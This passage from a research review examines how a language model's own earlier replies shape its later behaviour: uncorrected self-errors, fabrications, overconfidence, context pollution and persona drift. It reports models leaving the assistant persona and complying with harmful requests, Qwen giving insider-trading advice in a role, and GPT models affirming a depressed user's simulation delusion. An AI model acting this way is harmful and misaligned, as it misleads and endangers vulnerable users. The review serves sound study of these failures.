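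Models also seem to correct other people's errors more readily than their own. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) found that when the same error came from outside or appeared in a model's own output, models often corrected the outside error but continued past their own. *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (2026) puts the average rate of this blind spot at 64.5% across 14 open models, and reports that adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced it by 89%.

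Adding "Wait" gives a model no information about its mistake, so the models must already have been able to find it. A firm belief in the false statement is therefore unlikely to explain most of these cases. In human writing, "Wait" often comes before a correction, while most sentences continue from the previous one without questioning it. Adding the word may work because it makes the author look like someone who has noticed a problem.

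### Fabricated claims in a model's own text

In most of these experiments, the researchers chose or altered the errors. *Reliability Scales Inversely* (Chakrabarti, 2026) studied errors that the models made in their own sampled text. Qwen3 models of four sizes wrote long answers to factual questions, and another model searched the web to check each claim. Chakrabarti compared how often a claim was unsupported after a supported claim and after an unsupported one. The table covers only responses that contained both kinds of claim, which is meant to reduce the influence of topics that a model knows nothing about. We calculated the last column ourselves.

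| Parameters | Unsupported after a supported claim | Unsupported after an unsupported claim | Ratio | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 74% | 80% | 1.08 | 6 points |
| 1.7 billion | 48% | 68% | 1.40 | 20 points |
| 4 billion | 39% | 60% | 1.54 | 21 points |
| 8 billion | 29% | 50% | 1.71 | 21 points |

The ratio of the unsupported-claim rate after an unsupported claim to the rate after a supported one rises with model size, and Chakrabarti concludes that fabrications snowball faster in larger models. But the difference between the two rates hardly changes after the smallest model. The smallest model's ratio also couldn't have been higher than 1.35, because 74% of its claims were unsupported even after a supported one. Both rates are lower in larger models, so the table doesn't show that their answers as a whole are less reliable.

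It also doesn't establish that one false claim causes the next. Suppose 20% of a model's claims are unsupported on familiar topics and 60% on obscure ones, half of its claims are about each, and no claim affects any other. An unsupported claim is then more likely to come from an obscure topic, and so is the claim after it. The next claim is unsupported 50% of the time after an unsupported claim and 33% after a supported one, a ratio of 1.5. Nearly all sufficiently long responses would contain both supported and unsupported claims, so Chakrabarti's restriction wouldn't remove this effect.

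Chakrabarti's own explanation rests on comparing the model with a stronger one, the oracle. For each candidate next word x, he calculates

δ(x) = log P<sub>model</sub>(x) − log P<sub>oracle</sub>(x).

δ is positive if the model gives the word a higher probability than the oracle does. Bias is the average of δ over the words the model might draw, and measures how much the model overestimates their probability. Risk is the variance of δ, and measures how much this overestimate varies across those words.

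Suppose that a model is writing where someone was born, and gives Leeds and York a probability of 50% each. Two possible oracles illustrate the difference:

| | Leeds | York | Elsewhere | Bias | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 50% | 50% | 0% | | |
| Oracle that doubts both cities | 25% | 25% | 50% | 0.69 | 0 |
| Oracle that favors Leeds | 90% | 7% | 3% | 0.69 | 1.63 |

The bias is the same with either oracle. Which city the model draws makes no difference if the oracle doubts both, but it matters a great deal if the oracle favors Leeds. If the model then samples "York", that word stays in the context, and later sentences may describe a childhood in York. Chakrabarti argues that sampling turns risk into lasting bias in this way. The model can't calculate its risk from its own probabilities, which are 50% for each city in both cases.

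To test this, Chakrabarti ran the oracle alongside the model. Whenever the model gave unusually little weight to the oracle's preferred word, he adjusted the model's next-word probabilities to lower the risk without changing the bias. The adjustment makes words less likely if their δ is far from the average in either direction, so it doesn't simply favor the oracle's choice. Across six models, it reduced the share of unsupported claims in the rest of the response by 35% to 74%. In Qwen3-8B, the share fell from 35% to 13%.

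The range gives the best setting for each model, which Chakrabarti picked after seeing the results, and the method requires access to a stronger model. He describes the result as an upper limit on what such a method could achieve. Increasing the risk instead brought no clear improvement on the Qwen3 and OLMo models, so disturbing the text wasn't enough by itself. The experiment therefore supports the claim that risky draws lead to false statements. It provides less evidence about how one false statement leads to another, because the adjustment can also prevent each false statement directly.

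A narrower version addresses this by adjusting only the words between two consecutive false claims. It prevented 21% to 60% of the second claims from being false. But Chakrabarti had selected these passages because the second claim was false, so redrawing the words without any adjustment would also have removed some of the errors. In the table of consecutive claims, where nothing was adjusted, the 8-billion-parameter model's next claim was false 50% of the time after a false one. With the adjustment, 61% to 67% of its second claims were still false. For the 4-billion-parameter model, the figures are 60% without the adjustment and 48% to 50% with it. The passages are not fully comparable, and each adjusted figure rests on fewer than 30 claims, but these results give little evidence that the adjustment did more than redrawing alone would have.

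A more direct test would be to replace a false claim the model had sampled with a true one of similar length and style, then sample many continuations from each version. The topic would be the same in both, so any difference in later errors would come from the claim itself.

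## What changes when a model's own earlier replies are hidden or replaced

If a model's earlier replies mislead it, removing them from the context should help. Editing the history can therefore be used to test for the effect and to repair it without retraining. A good test changes only the replies, while a repair just has to improve the answers.

### Choosing again with the first answer hidden

In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) asked models to pick a city's correct latitude from two options, such as 16.8 and 25.3 for Ban Pa Sak. The model then chose again, with its first answer either visible in the conversation or replaced by "xx". For this second choice, it received advice that supposedly came from another language model. The advice agreed with the first answer, contradicted it or was blank,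 and the prompt gave the adviser's accuracy, which ranged from 50% to 100%.

Gemma 3 12B, the model studied most closely, changed its answer in 32.5% of cases when the first answer was hidden and in 13.1% when it was visible. It never changed a visible answer when the advice was blank. Gemma 3 27B, GPT-4o and the reasoning model o1-preview also changed their answers 15 to 25 percentage points less often when those answers were visible.

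Keeping an answer may be reasonable. A model's judgment varies with the wording of the prompt, and GPT-4o changed 35% of its answers when those answers were hidden from it, even when the advice was blank. The first answer is a record of an earlier judgment, so giving it some weight could reduce this variation.

Confidence is a clearer test. Kumaran and colleagues didn't ask the model how sure it was, but calculated its confidence from the probabilities it gave the two options, rescaled to match its accuracy more closely. Kumaran (2026) later argued, in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, that a model's reported confidence mostly reflects how committed it is to its answer.

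When the model first answered, it had only the question and its own knowledge, and it still has both when it chooses again. Its answer therefore adds no evidence about the city. If θ is the correct option and a is the first answer, then

P(θ | question, do(a)) = P(θ | question),

and the model's confidence should stay the same. Displaying an answer also doesn't make it correct more often, so if a model's confidence matched its accuracy before, any average increase is overconfidence.

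With blank advice, Gemma 3 12B's confidence in its first answer ended up 0.21 too high when the answer was visible and almost exactly right when it was hidden. An error of that size would raise a model's confidence from 75% to 96%, an increase that Bayes' rule would justify if an independent adviser who is right 89% of the time had agreed with the model.

The table shows how far each model's average confidence in its first answer was above (+) or below (−) the value given by Bayes' rule.

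| Model | Blank advice, answer hidden | Blank advice, answer visible | Opposing advice, answer hidden | Opposing advice, answer visible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | +0.001 | +0.210 | −0.300 | +0.086 |
| Gemma 3 27B | −0.079 | +0.144 | −0.338 | +0.007 |
| GPT-4o | −0.154 | +0.136 | −0.312 | −0.250 |

The table also shows why hiding the answer is an unreliable fix. When the advice was blank, hiding the answer turned GPT-4o's overconfidence into underconfidence of about the same size. When the advice opposed the first answer, hiding that answer increased the error in all three models. Their confidence then changed by 2.4 to 3.4 times as much as it should have, an overreaction that seeing the answer partly canceled.

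### Copying, stored knowledge and ownership

Kumaran and colleagues ran three further experiments to find the source of the bias. The first tested whether the model was copying its earlier answer without rereading the question. They asked the model which of two numbers was even and, in some conversations, replaced its correct answer with the wrong one. The model changed 74.5% of the planted wrong answers but only 8.8% of its own correct ones, so it must have used the question. It still kept about a quarter of the wrong answers, even though the task was very easy. The result also doesn't rule out copying on harder questions, where the model has less reason to reject the answer it is shown.

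They also tested whether text in the context might simply outweigh knowledge stored in the model's weights. They invented cities and put 400 city-latitude pairs in the prompt, so that both the facts and the earlier answer were in the context. The model still changed its answer less often when the earlier answer was visible (17.2% of cases) than when it was hidden (33.2%).

In the last experiment, the prompt attributed the first answer to another language model of similar size. The bias disappeared: the model changed the answer in 31.3% of cases when it was hidden and 33.2% when it was visible. This is hard to explain by copying or by a tendency to stay close to any number or letter already on the page, because the answer could be visible whether it was attributed to the model itself or to another model. But the prompt also described the other model's accuracy as unknown, which may have been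 a reason to ignore its answer. Stating an accuracy equal to the model's own would have separated the effect of ownership from the effect of doubt about accuracy.

Kumaran and colleagues suggest that a visible answer substitutes for the evidence that produced it. This is close to an auto-suggestive delusion, since it amounts to including the factor P(a | θ) for an answer that wasn't based on new evidence. They also mention a drive for self-consistency, which would make the model more likely to repeat an answer without changing its belief about the city. The experiments don't separate these two explanations.

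The simplest form of the delusion doesn't predict the effect of attribution. A model that treats its own text exactly like other people's should give an answer the same weight whether the answer is presented as its own or as another model's. An ideal reasoner would give more weight to the other model's answer, because that answer may draw on information the reasoner lacks. Gemma instead gave more weight to the answer presented as its own. Its error seems to depend on that attribution rather than on a failure to distinguish its own answers from others'.

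*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and Von Der Wense, 2026) reports the same pattern. Across six open models, three benchmarks and three ways of measuring confidence, models were up to 26% more confident in their own answers than in identical answers from a user. The bias appeared for both right and wrong answers.

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues propose presenting the model's answer as the user's when asking how confident the model is, which is a less drastic fix than deletion. This improved the match between confidence and accuracy by up to 26%. They acknowledge that it doesn't change the model itself or address what in training causes overconfidence.

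Relabeling also replaces one false description with another. A user's answer can carry information the model lacks, so in principle it deserves more weight than the model's own, but the method works because these models give users' answers less weight. It could backfire in a model that readily defers to users, as some models did in the programming tests by Nam and colleagues.

### Real conversations with less history

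In ordinary conversations, users may refer back to a model's long replies, so hiding them can also remove useful information. Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, tested this on 350 logged conversations of five to ten exchanges each. Four models, from Qwen3-4B to GPT-5.2, answered the users' messages with either the full history or a reduced version. GPT-5 then judged which reply was better and which stayed more on topic. One of the researchers checked 80 of these judgments and agreed with more than 90% of them.

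| What the model saw besides the current message | Models with comparable quality | Models that stayed on topic comparably well |
|---|---|---|
| User messages and a one-sentence summary of each reply | 3 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| The last exchange only | 3 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| User messages only | 1 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Nothing | 0 of 4 | 0 of 4 |

"Comparable" is a generous standard here, because it includes cases where the full history was clearly better, as long as the gap between the two confidence intervals was at most ten percentage points. Still, the summaries often did better than the full history, and they shortened the models' later replies by about a quarter.

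So much of the history could be removed partly because many messages didn't depend on it. Huang and colleagues had GPT-5 classify the users' messages after the first. It classified 36.4% as new requests that could be answered alone, such as a request to describe an imaginary Christopher Nolan film. Another 30.5% gave specific feedback on an earlier turn, and 33.1% referred back without such feedback. Removing the model's earlier replies did little harm on new requests, but it made Qwen3-4B and GPT-5.2 do worse on follow-up messages.

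In the main comparison, other models had written the earlier replies, which came from the logs. When Huang and colleagues used each model's own replies instead, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B and GPT-OSS-20B did better with the replies removed, although both had benefited from keeping the logged ones. Their own text may have misled them more because it was theirs. A simpler explanation is that the logged replies were more useful because they came from stronger models.

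Huang and colleagues use the term context pollution for errors, false claims and stylistic habits that spread from earlier replies to later ones. In one conversation, a user asked for code to analyze data with a method called UMAP, then later asked for code that used a different method, t-SNE. With its earlier reply in the context, the model carried over a setting from the UMAP code and introduced a bug. It wrote correct code when that reply was left out.

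Another model, Claude Haiku 4.5, classified 104 of GPT-5.2's 729 turns (14.3%) as showing context pollution. In the most common kind, with 39 cases, GPT-5.2 followed the direction of an earlier reply despite a new instruction. Another 30 cases involved reused code. Only 27, or less than 4% of all turns, involved a false fact that GPT-5.2 repeated or treated as true. These most resemble an auto-suggestive delusion. Many of the others could arise from copying, without any false belief about the world.

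To check whether long contexts were the cause, Huang and colleagues replaced the earlier replies with unrelated Wikipedia passages or code of the same length. All 96 cases of the three most common kinds of error disappeared. A reply can't carry over a bug or a false claim that is no longer in the context, so this result shows only that length alone didn't produce these errors, not that GPT-5.2 made fewer errors overall. In one case, the model apologized for the "unrelated garbage text" in its earlier replies, so it had treated the planted passages as its own.

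A test on 103 math word problems is more informative because the answers are known. The user revealed the details of each problem over several messages. In this setting, models often guess at missing details and try to solve the problem too early. They were less accurate than when they saw the whole problem at once, and removing their earlier replies recovered part of the lost accuracy. In one conversation, a detail that the model invented early on persisted for several turns and led to a wrong final answer. The real details were all in the user's messages, so removing the model's replies didn't remove any facts it needed.

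### Replacing replies with a neutral word

*What if LLMs Ate Their Words* by Li, Li and colleagues (2026) extended this test to 627 problems in six areas: function calls, programming, database queries, math, summaries and descriptions of data. Five models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Grok 4.5, received each problem either all at once or in pieces. Receiving it in pieces lowered their average scores by 0.137 to 0.224 on a scale from 0 to 1.

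Li and colleagues then replayed the conversations, keeping the user messages but replacing every earlier reply with the word "Acknowledged", and had the model write a new final answer. Across 2,973 conversations, the average score rose from 0.550 to 0.577. The gain of 0.027 is about a seventh of the average loss from receiving the problem in pieces. The replacement also removed replies that had been helping, so the models' own replies may have caused more than a seventh of the loss.

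The effects on some tasks and models were much larger than the average. Scores rose by 0.223 on function calls but fell by 0.133 on programming. They also fell by 0.149 for DeepSeek V3.2 across all tasks. On tasks scored only as right or wrong, the replacement turned 303 of 595 failures (51%) into successes and 195 of 1,329 successes (15%) into failures. The net gain was only 108 of 1,924 conversations because there were originally more than twice as many successes as failures.

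Replacing replies with one word also makes the context much shorter, which could help by itself. Li and colleagues checked this by repeating "Acknowledged" until each replacement had as many words as the original reply. In 264 conversations tested both ways, the single word raised scores by 0.069 and the longer filler by 0.068, so shortening the context doesn't explain the gain. The gains were larger here than in the full set because this sample was different and much smaller, so 0.027 is the better estimate of the overall effect.

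Li and colleagues replaced one reply at a time to find out which ones mattered. They selected 237 conversations in which the model had done clearly worse than when it saw the whole problem at once. After each replacement, the model answered all the later user messages again, with their wording unchanged. In 63.7% of the conversations, at least one replacement improved the final score.

That figure depends partly on the number of attempts. The researchers tried about six replacements per conversation and counted a conversation as improved if any of them helped. If each replay had a 15% chance of improving the score for reasons unrelated to the replacement, six attempts would produce at least one improvement 62% of the time. The choice of conversations also favored improvements, since most had ended in outright failure and could not score lower.

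The rate of chance improvements is unknown, because Li and colleagues don't report replaying these conversations with nothing replaced. But they reran 60 of the most influential replacements twice at temperature 0. In 72% of cases, the replacement had the same effect (helping, hurting or making no difference) in all three runs. Some of the effects are therefore fairly stable, but the 63.7% probably includes some chance improvements.

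The results for single replies are less affected by the number of attempts. With each conversation weighted equally, 31.5% of replacements helped, 57.6% made no difference and 10.8% hurt. A reply's distance from the end of the conversation had almost no relation to its effect. A sliding window, which helped on the running-sum task by removing older turns, would therefore often remove the wrong replies here.

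### What deletion loses

An intervention on the model's reply removes only what the reply would imply about hidden facts if an informed person had written it. Deleting the reply also removes its content, and some of what the user wrote may no longer make sense without it.

The restaurant example shows the difference. As before, the two dishes start out equally likely, an employee's statement changes the odds by a factor of 19, and a customer's correction changes them by a factor of 4. The model samples "cheeseburgers", but this time the customer replies, "No, the other one."

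| How the model treats its own reply | Probability of cheeseburgers |
|---|---|
| Conditions on it | 83% |
| Deletes it | 50% |
| Intervenes on it | 20% |

Without the first reply, "the other one" could mean either dish, so the customer's evidence is lost. If the customer had instead said, "The menu lists tacos," and this were equally strong evidence, deletion would also give 20%. Deletion works well when the user's messages make sense on their own, as they did in the math problems.

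Hiding a reply may also fail to remove the misleading evidence. If the customer says, "No, not cheeseburgers," the model can work out what the missing reply probably was. It might then treat the inferred reply as if an informed employee had written it, just as it would have treated the original.

In one of the conversations Huang and colleagues collected, a user asked for references and then wrote that the second one wasn't working. A model that can't see the list it gave doesn't know which reference to replace. The same problem may explain why replacing earlier replies hurt programming performance in Li and colleagues' experiment, since later messages can build on code the model has already written. The loss can be greater for an AI agent that uses software tools. For example, a search that finds no files is nearly useless as evidence unless the agent knows what it searched for.

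Deleting a model's earlier replies also removes choices made in them, such as the object in twenty questions or the narrator of a story, so later text may contradict those choices.

Summaries avoid some of these losses. If a summary records that the assistant said the restaurant serves cheeseburgers, the model can still interpret "the other one". But the summary also preserves the false claim, and the model may rely on it as readily as it relied on the original reply. The benefit of summaries in ordinary conversations may therefore come mostly from removing old code, repetition and digressions.

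### Choosing which replies to keep

Since deletion helps in some cases and hurts in others, Huang and colleagues trained a filter to choose between keeping and deleting the model's earlier replies. For each new message, the filter uses features such as the length of the history, the type of request and numerical representations of the text to predict whether the judge would prefer a reply written with the full history. It keeps the earlier replies if the expected benefit is large enough to justify processing the extra text.

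For GPT-5.2, the filter retained more than 99% of the performance of always using the full history while using 87% of the tokens, a modest saving with no improvement in the answers. It was also weak at predicting when the full history would be better, with an F1 score of 0.61. A score of 1 would mean that it found every such case and raised no false alarms. None of the individual features had a statistically significant relationship with the judge's preference.

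This filter keeps or removes all the replies together, so a more precise one would have to judge each reply separately. Li and colleagues' one-at-a-time replacements could supply training examples, but each example requires replaying a conversation and scoring the result against a known answer. Li and colleagues also looked inside Qwen3-14B for signs that a reply was influential, and found none that held across tasks.

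Even a perfect filter of this kind could only keep a reply or remove it. In the restaurant example, this is a choice between 83% and 50%, when the right answer is 20%.

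## Drift of character in long conversations

Li and colleagues replaced a model's earlier replies with a neutral word and scored how well it then solved problems. They didn't test its character, which its own replies might also affect. If an assistant writes something mystical and then treats it as evidence of who is speaking, its next reply should be more mystical.

A transcript in which an assistant grows stranger turn by turn isn't enough to show this, because the user's messages usually change too. Even an ideal sampler also tends to settle on one persona over a long text, as the martingale analysis showed.

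### What self-caused drift would look like

A proper test would keep the user's messages fixed and vary only the model's replies. Researchers could take a conversation in which a model drifted, replace its replies with in-character ones of similar length, and then put the same new question to the model after each version. The contribution of the model's own text would be

D(u, a) − D(u, a′),

where u stands for the user's messages, a for the replies that the model gave, and a′ for the in-character replies. D measures how far the answer to the new question departs from the intended persona. If the difference is zero, the drift came from the user's messages, the length of the context or some other source. If it is positive and lasts through several more turns with identical user messages, the drift sustains itself.

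This test could underestimate the effect in real conversations, where a strange reply may lead the user to write something stranger. A positive result also wouldn't show that the model had drawn a conclusion about its persona, because it might just be copying its earlier style.

### Losing an assigned role

In *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs* (2024), Li, Liu and colleagues had two copies of LLaMA2-chat-70B talk to each other for eight rounds. Each copy had its own system prompt, such as an instruction to reply in French or to be very joyful. To measure drift at a given round, they replaced the partner's message with a test question and scored the answer with a short program, such as one that estimated the probability that the answer was in French.

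In 200 conversations, the model followed its own instruction less and less and gradually adopted its partner's. It must have first picked this up from the partner's text, because nothing in its own prompt called for it. Once the model had begun to imitate its partner, its own replies may have added to the effect, but the experiment didn't vary those replies separately.

Li, Liu and colleagues suspected that the system prompt was losing influence, so they measured the share of attention it received in a smaller model, LLaMA2-7B. In the attention head they show, this share stayed nearly level while the model wrote a reply and dropped sharply between turns. If length alone were responsible, the share should also have fallen during the replies. The pattern suggests that the conversation partner's words displaced the prompt more than the model's own did, but the researchers note that they only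 observed the drop in attention and the drift occurring together.

*Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) reviews later work and adds sycophancy as a possible cause. Post-training rewards agreeable and socially expected answers, which may pull a model away from an unusual or unpleasant persona. Such drift wouldn't require the model to learn anything from its own replies either.

Some apparent drift comes from confusion about who is speaking. In *SPASM*, Luo and Laban (2026) simulated conversations between a client with an assigned persona and an adviser, with a language model playing each part. They compared ordinary transcripts with transcripts that labeled each turn, for the model reading it, as its own or its partner's. Human raters found that a speaker had slipped into its partner's role in 9% to 82% of conversations with ordinary transcripts, depending on the pair of models, and in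 none with labeled transcripts. An automatic judge still flagged 3% to 24% of the conversations with labeled transcripts.

The labels had a smaller effect on persona drift. Luo and Laban asked the client about its concerns, emotions and motivation before and during the conversation. They turned each answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning and measured drift as one minus the cosine similarity between the early and late answers, so zero means no measured change. The new labels lowered drift by 0.006 to 0.042. But this measure also counts appropriate changes as drift. A client who arrives anxious and gets good advice should describe different emotions at the end.

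### The Assistant Axis

A chatbot can also drift without an assigned role, by leaving the default assistant persona that post-training gave it. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, looked for this persona in the internal activity of Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They used the following procedure:

1. They listed 275 roles, such as consultant, bard and ghost, and prepared five system prompts for each. The model answered the same 240 questions under each prompt, which gave 1,200 answers per role.
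2. A judge model removed the answers that didn't take on the role.
3. For each role, the researchers averaged the model's internal activity over the remaining answers. They did the same for answers that the model gave as its normal self.
4. They subtracted the average of the role results from the result for the normal assistant. The difference is a direction in the model's internal activity, which they call the Assistant Axis.

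A reply's projection onto this axis measures how far its average activity lies in the assistant's direction. The axis closely matched the main direction along which the roles differed. Shifting the model's activity along the axis also changed its behavior. When the researchers told Qwen that it was a debugger and asked its name, it normally answered that it was Qwen, a language model. When they pushed its activity away from the assistant end, it introduced itself as Alex Carter, a software developer with over ten years of experience.

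The axis seems to partly predate post-training. Pushing base models toward the assistant end produced more text by helpful human characters, such as therapists and consultants.

Lu and colleagues then tracked the models' positions in conversations of up to 15 turns, with one of three other models playing the user. They ran 100 conversations for each pairing in each of four areas. The models stayed close to the assistant persona when they helped with coding or writing, but drifted away from it in therapy-like conversations and in philosophical discussions about AI. All three models showed this pattern, whichever model played the user.

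The assistants in these conversations had no system prompt, so fading instructions can't explain the drift.

Leaving the default persona made harmful answers more likely but didn't guarantee them. Lu and colleagues gave each model a role, asked it a harmless question and then made a harmful request. The further its first answer was from the assistant end, the more often it complied, with correlations between 0.39 and 0.52 across the models. The type of role also mattered, since "angel" and "demon" were about equally far from the assistant, but models playing the demon complied more often. The role instructions were still in the context at the second turn, so this experiment can't show whether the model's own first answer had any influence.

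### The latest message or the previous state

If drift reinforces itself, a model's position on the axis should depend on where it was one turn earlier. Lu and colleagues used the content of 15,000 user messages to predict the position of the model's next reply and, separately, how far the position had moved since the previous reply. The messages explained 53% to 77% of the variation in position but only 10% of the variation in movement. Lu and colleagues conclude that the position depends mostly on the latest message and less on where the model was before.

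The figures fit a model whose persona carries nothing over between turns. Suppose the latest message accounts for 65% of the variation in position and chance accounts for the rest. Conversations tend to stay on one topic, so successive messages will pull the model in similar directions. If their effects have a correlation of 0.55, the latest message will explain only about 10% of the change in position from one turn to the next.

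But a model that depends entirely on its previous state could produce similar figures. Suppose each reply stays close to the persona of the one before, with small random changes, and users pick up the tone of the model's replies. A user's message would then predict the model's next position well without affecting it, and wouldn't predict the movement at all. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that each user message depends on the conversation so far, but neither of their predictions used the model's previous position, so they can't distinguish this case from one where the user's message does affect the model.

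In one of their conversations, the first message told Qwen to play an information broker who helps with insider trading, and Qwen gave unethical advice for several turns. The user then asked for ordinary explanations, such as how a hobby trader should do research. After enough of these, Qwen returned to the assistant's usual range, and in half of the samples it refused the next harmful request, which was for help getting a fake passport. All its earlier replies as the broker were still in the context, but they didn't keep it in that role. They may have slowed its return, since one ordinary question wasn't enough to bring it back.

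Simhi, Barez and colleagues (2026), in *Old Habits Die Hard*, studied how conversational history affects later behavior in three model families and six datasets. They treated each conversation as a chain in which the next state depends on the present one. When behavior persisted from turn to turn, the model's internal activity also tended to stay similar, which they describe as a geometric trap. The model's own replies could cause this persistence, but so could a user who keeps asking for the same kind of thing.

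### Coding sessions with thousands of steps

Lu and colleagues found little drift in short coding conversations. *CONTEXTECHO* (Ding, Yu and colleagues, 2026) examined 57 real sessions with coding agents, donated by users and up to 2,484 user turns long. At chosen points, the researchers copied the context, asked the model an unrelated question in the copy, and then discarded the copy so that the test couldn't affect the session. The main questions were about the model itself, such as its favorite programming language.

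A judge model scored each answer from 0 to 3 for how closely it matched the reserved manner of a typical assistant. Each model also answered after meaningless filler with the same length and turn structure as the real session. The drift gap is the average score after the filler minus the average score after the real session. A model with a large gap might say it has no preferences after the filler, but choose Python after the real session.

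Ding and colleagues tested 23 models on one session with 1,242 user turns. The gap was at least 0.30 in 17 of them. It was 0.83 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and close to zero for Claude Opus 4.1 and Llama 3.3 70B.

However, none of these gaps measures drift from a model's own history, which Ding and colleagues say remains untested for all 23 models. Every model read a session from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, with Claude's replies in the assistant's turns. The figures therefore measure how readily a model adopts the manner of text labeled as its own.

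In the full set of sessions, the gap was already there at the first measuring point and shrank slightly afterwards. Shuffling a session, or replacing it with an unrelated real one, made almost no difference. These results count against a process in which every reply strengthens the persona. But a model might instead infer a persona from the first few dozen replies and learn little from the rest. In the earlier example with two authors, a small surplus of marker words was enough to make the model nearly certain.

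Compaction in long sessions also provides a natural experiment. When the context gets too full, the software replaces older parts with a summary, which removes many of the assistant's exact words. Across 169 compactions, the gap changed by an average of −0.03 (95% confidence interval −0.074 to +0.019). Ding and colleagues conclude that compaction neither resets the drift nor meaningfully increases it.

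The result rules out a full reset but not a partial one. Claude Sonnet 5, the model tested, had an average gap of only 0.165, so a fall of 0.074 would remove 45% of it. Compaction also removes user messages and the output of software tools, so even a clear fall wouldn't have shown that the assistant's replies were responsible.

The size of the drift depends heavily on which model judges it. Across five judge models, Sonnet 5's average gap ranged from −0.116 to +0.166, so it may not have drifted at all. Differences between the models being judged are more reliable. With the main judge, the gap for newer models ranged from 0.01 for GPT-6 to 1.20 for Claude Opus 5.

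A few recent lines can apparently outweigh much of a long conversation. Ding and colleagues reversed most of the drift by inserting a reminder of two brief exchanges, about 78 tokens in total, which raised Sonnet 5's average score from 1.54 to 2.91. This result is less impressive than it looks because the reminder told the model that it has no aesthetic preferences, which nearly answers some of the test questions. But similar exchanges about unrelated matters, such as converting units, still raised the score to about 2.

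### Conversations without a human

When two copies of a model talk to each other, the model writes everything in the context after the opening instructions, so no person supplies new evidence. Ko and Geiping (2026), in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, used this set-up to see how conversations develop without human input. Pairs of copies debated 20 controversial topics, usually for 20 turns. The researchers turned each reply into a list of 384 numbers representing its content and style, and subtracted the average for its topic.

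The debates began in a shared region, but each model's debates then moved toward their own characteristic area. This also happened when the copies had no assigned sides, and repeated runs ended in similar places. Ko and Geiping call these areas attractors, after the states that a physical system tends to settle into.

Their numerical evidence for separate areas is weaker than they suggest. They score each model by taking the average squared distance between its endpoints and those of the nearest other model, then dividing by its own spread. They treat a score above 1 as a sign of separation, but the score can never be below 1, and two models with identical distributions of endpoints would score 2. All eight models in their table scored above 1, and four of them scored below 2. The plotted paths and repeated runs are better evidence.

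An attractor also doesn't require self-reinforcement. All the debates on a topic start from the same opening statement, but the context later consists mostly of one model's writing, so models with different styles would move apart even if each kept writing in its usual way. When the models weren't assigned sides, each one's reported stance leveled off at its own typical value and didn't keep getting more extreme, which doesn't suggest a general tendency for models to amplify their own opinions.

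The strongest candidate for amplification is the "spiritual bliss" attractor, which Anthropic reported and named in 2025. According to Ko and Geiping, more than 90% of conversations between copies of Claude Opus 4 moved from philosophy to mutual gratitude and then to symbolic messages. One proposed explanation is that each copy replies in a slightly more positive tone than the other used. If the tone grew 10% stronger with every turn, it would be nearly seven times as strong after 20 turns.

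Ordinary conditioning on the model's own text would explain such a consistent direction only if the model had given this persona a probability of about 90% from the start. Otherwise, something must push the conversation the same way at each turn, and a trained preference for warm, agreeable replies could do that. Each copy also reads the other's words as a user's, so the effect may depend more on each copy agreeing with its partner than on it trusting its own words.

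Ko and Geiping also paired different models. On average, the two models ended 23.6% closer together than when each debated itself. The figure was 68% for GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 nano, while Grok 4.1 and Gemini Flash ended slightly further apart. Partners of Claude Haiku picked up its habit of commenting on the conversation itself. Another speaker's text can therefore change a model's characteristic end state.

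### One history that moved models in opposite directions

In *"AI Psychosis" in Context*, Nicholls, Hutto and colleagues (2026) gave five models the same disturbing conversation, presented as their own history. In it, a researcher played Lee, a depressed and isolated man who comes to believe that reality is a computer simulation, and GPT-5 Instant went along with him. By the end of the 116 turns, the model had taken the name Anima, claimed to be becoming conscious and helped Lee keep a log of evidence for the simulation.

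The researchers then sent each model test messages, for example one in which Lee proposes to stop taking his psychiatric medication. The messages came with no history, with the first 50 turns or with all 116. Human raters, who didn't know which model had written which answer, scored each answer from 0 to 3 for risky behavior, such as confirming the delusion, and for safe behavior, such as referring Lee to outside help. The table gives averages over the test messages.

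| Model and score | No history | 50 turns | 116 turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, risk | 0.77 | 1.50 | 2.12 |
| GPT-4o, safety | 0.71 | 0.31 | 0.15 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, safety | 1.96 | 2.79 | 2.47 |

Gemini 3 Pro's risk rose from 0.90 to 2.08. GPT-5.2 Instant became safer over the first 50 turns, with its safety score rising from 1.71 to 2.71. Grok 4.1 Fast was already risky without any conversation history.

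GPT-4o adopted the character in the assistant's turns. It said that it had no emotions or consciousness when it saw no history, but described itself as an emergent mind after the full history. Claude and GPT-5.2 often treated the same replies as mistakes and apologized for them, although another model had written them. Treating them as mistakes is the right response if a developer has fixed the persona. Claude didn't always do so, and in one answer it told Lee that the log was real while warning him not to recruit followers.

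These results show that out-of-character text under a model's own label doesn't always pull the model further out of character. They don't show how much of the change came from that text, because Lee's messages and Anima's replies always appeared together and both became more extreme. Lee's messages alone could have made a careful model more cautious, since a single message gives little sign of illness and 50 turns give plenty. Each model also gave only one answer to each test message at each length, although a few repeated answers were mostly consistent.

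### Replaying a conversation with the same user messages

The nearest approach to the test set out above is a set of replays by Lu and colleagues. They used a method called activation capping, which keeps a model from moving too far from the assistant end of the axis. At selected layers of the network, the software changes the internal activity h according to

h ← h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0),

where v is the Assistant Axis, scaled to length one, ⟨h, v⟩ is the current position on it and τ is the lowest position allowed. If τ is 5 and the position is 3, the formula moves it up to 5. If the position is 7, nothing changes.

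Lu and colleagues first tested capping on 1,100 prompts that assign the model a persona to elicit harmful answers. Capping reduced harmful answers by nearly 60% without lowering performance on tests of instruction following, knowledge, math and emotional intelligence. They chose the setting after comparing many on these same tests, so the figure may somewhat overstate the benefit. It also measures resistance to single prompts rather than drift over a conversation.

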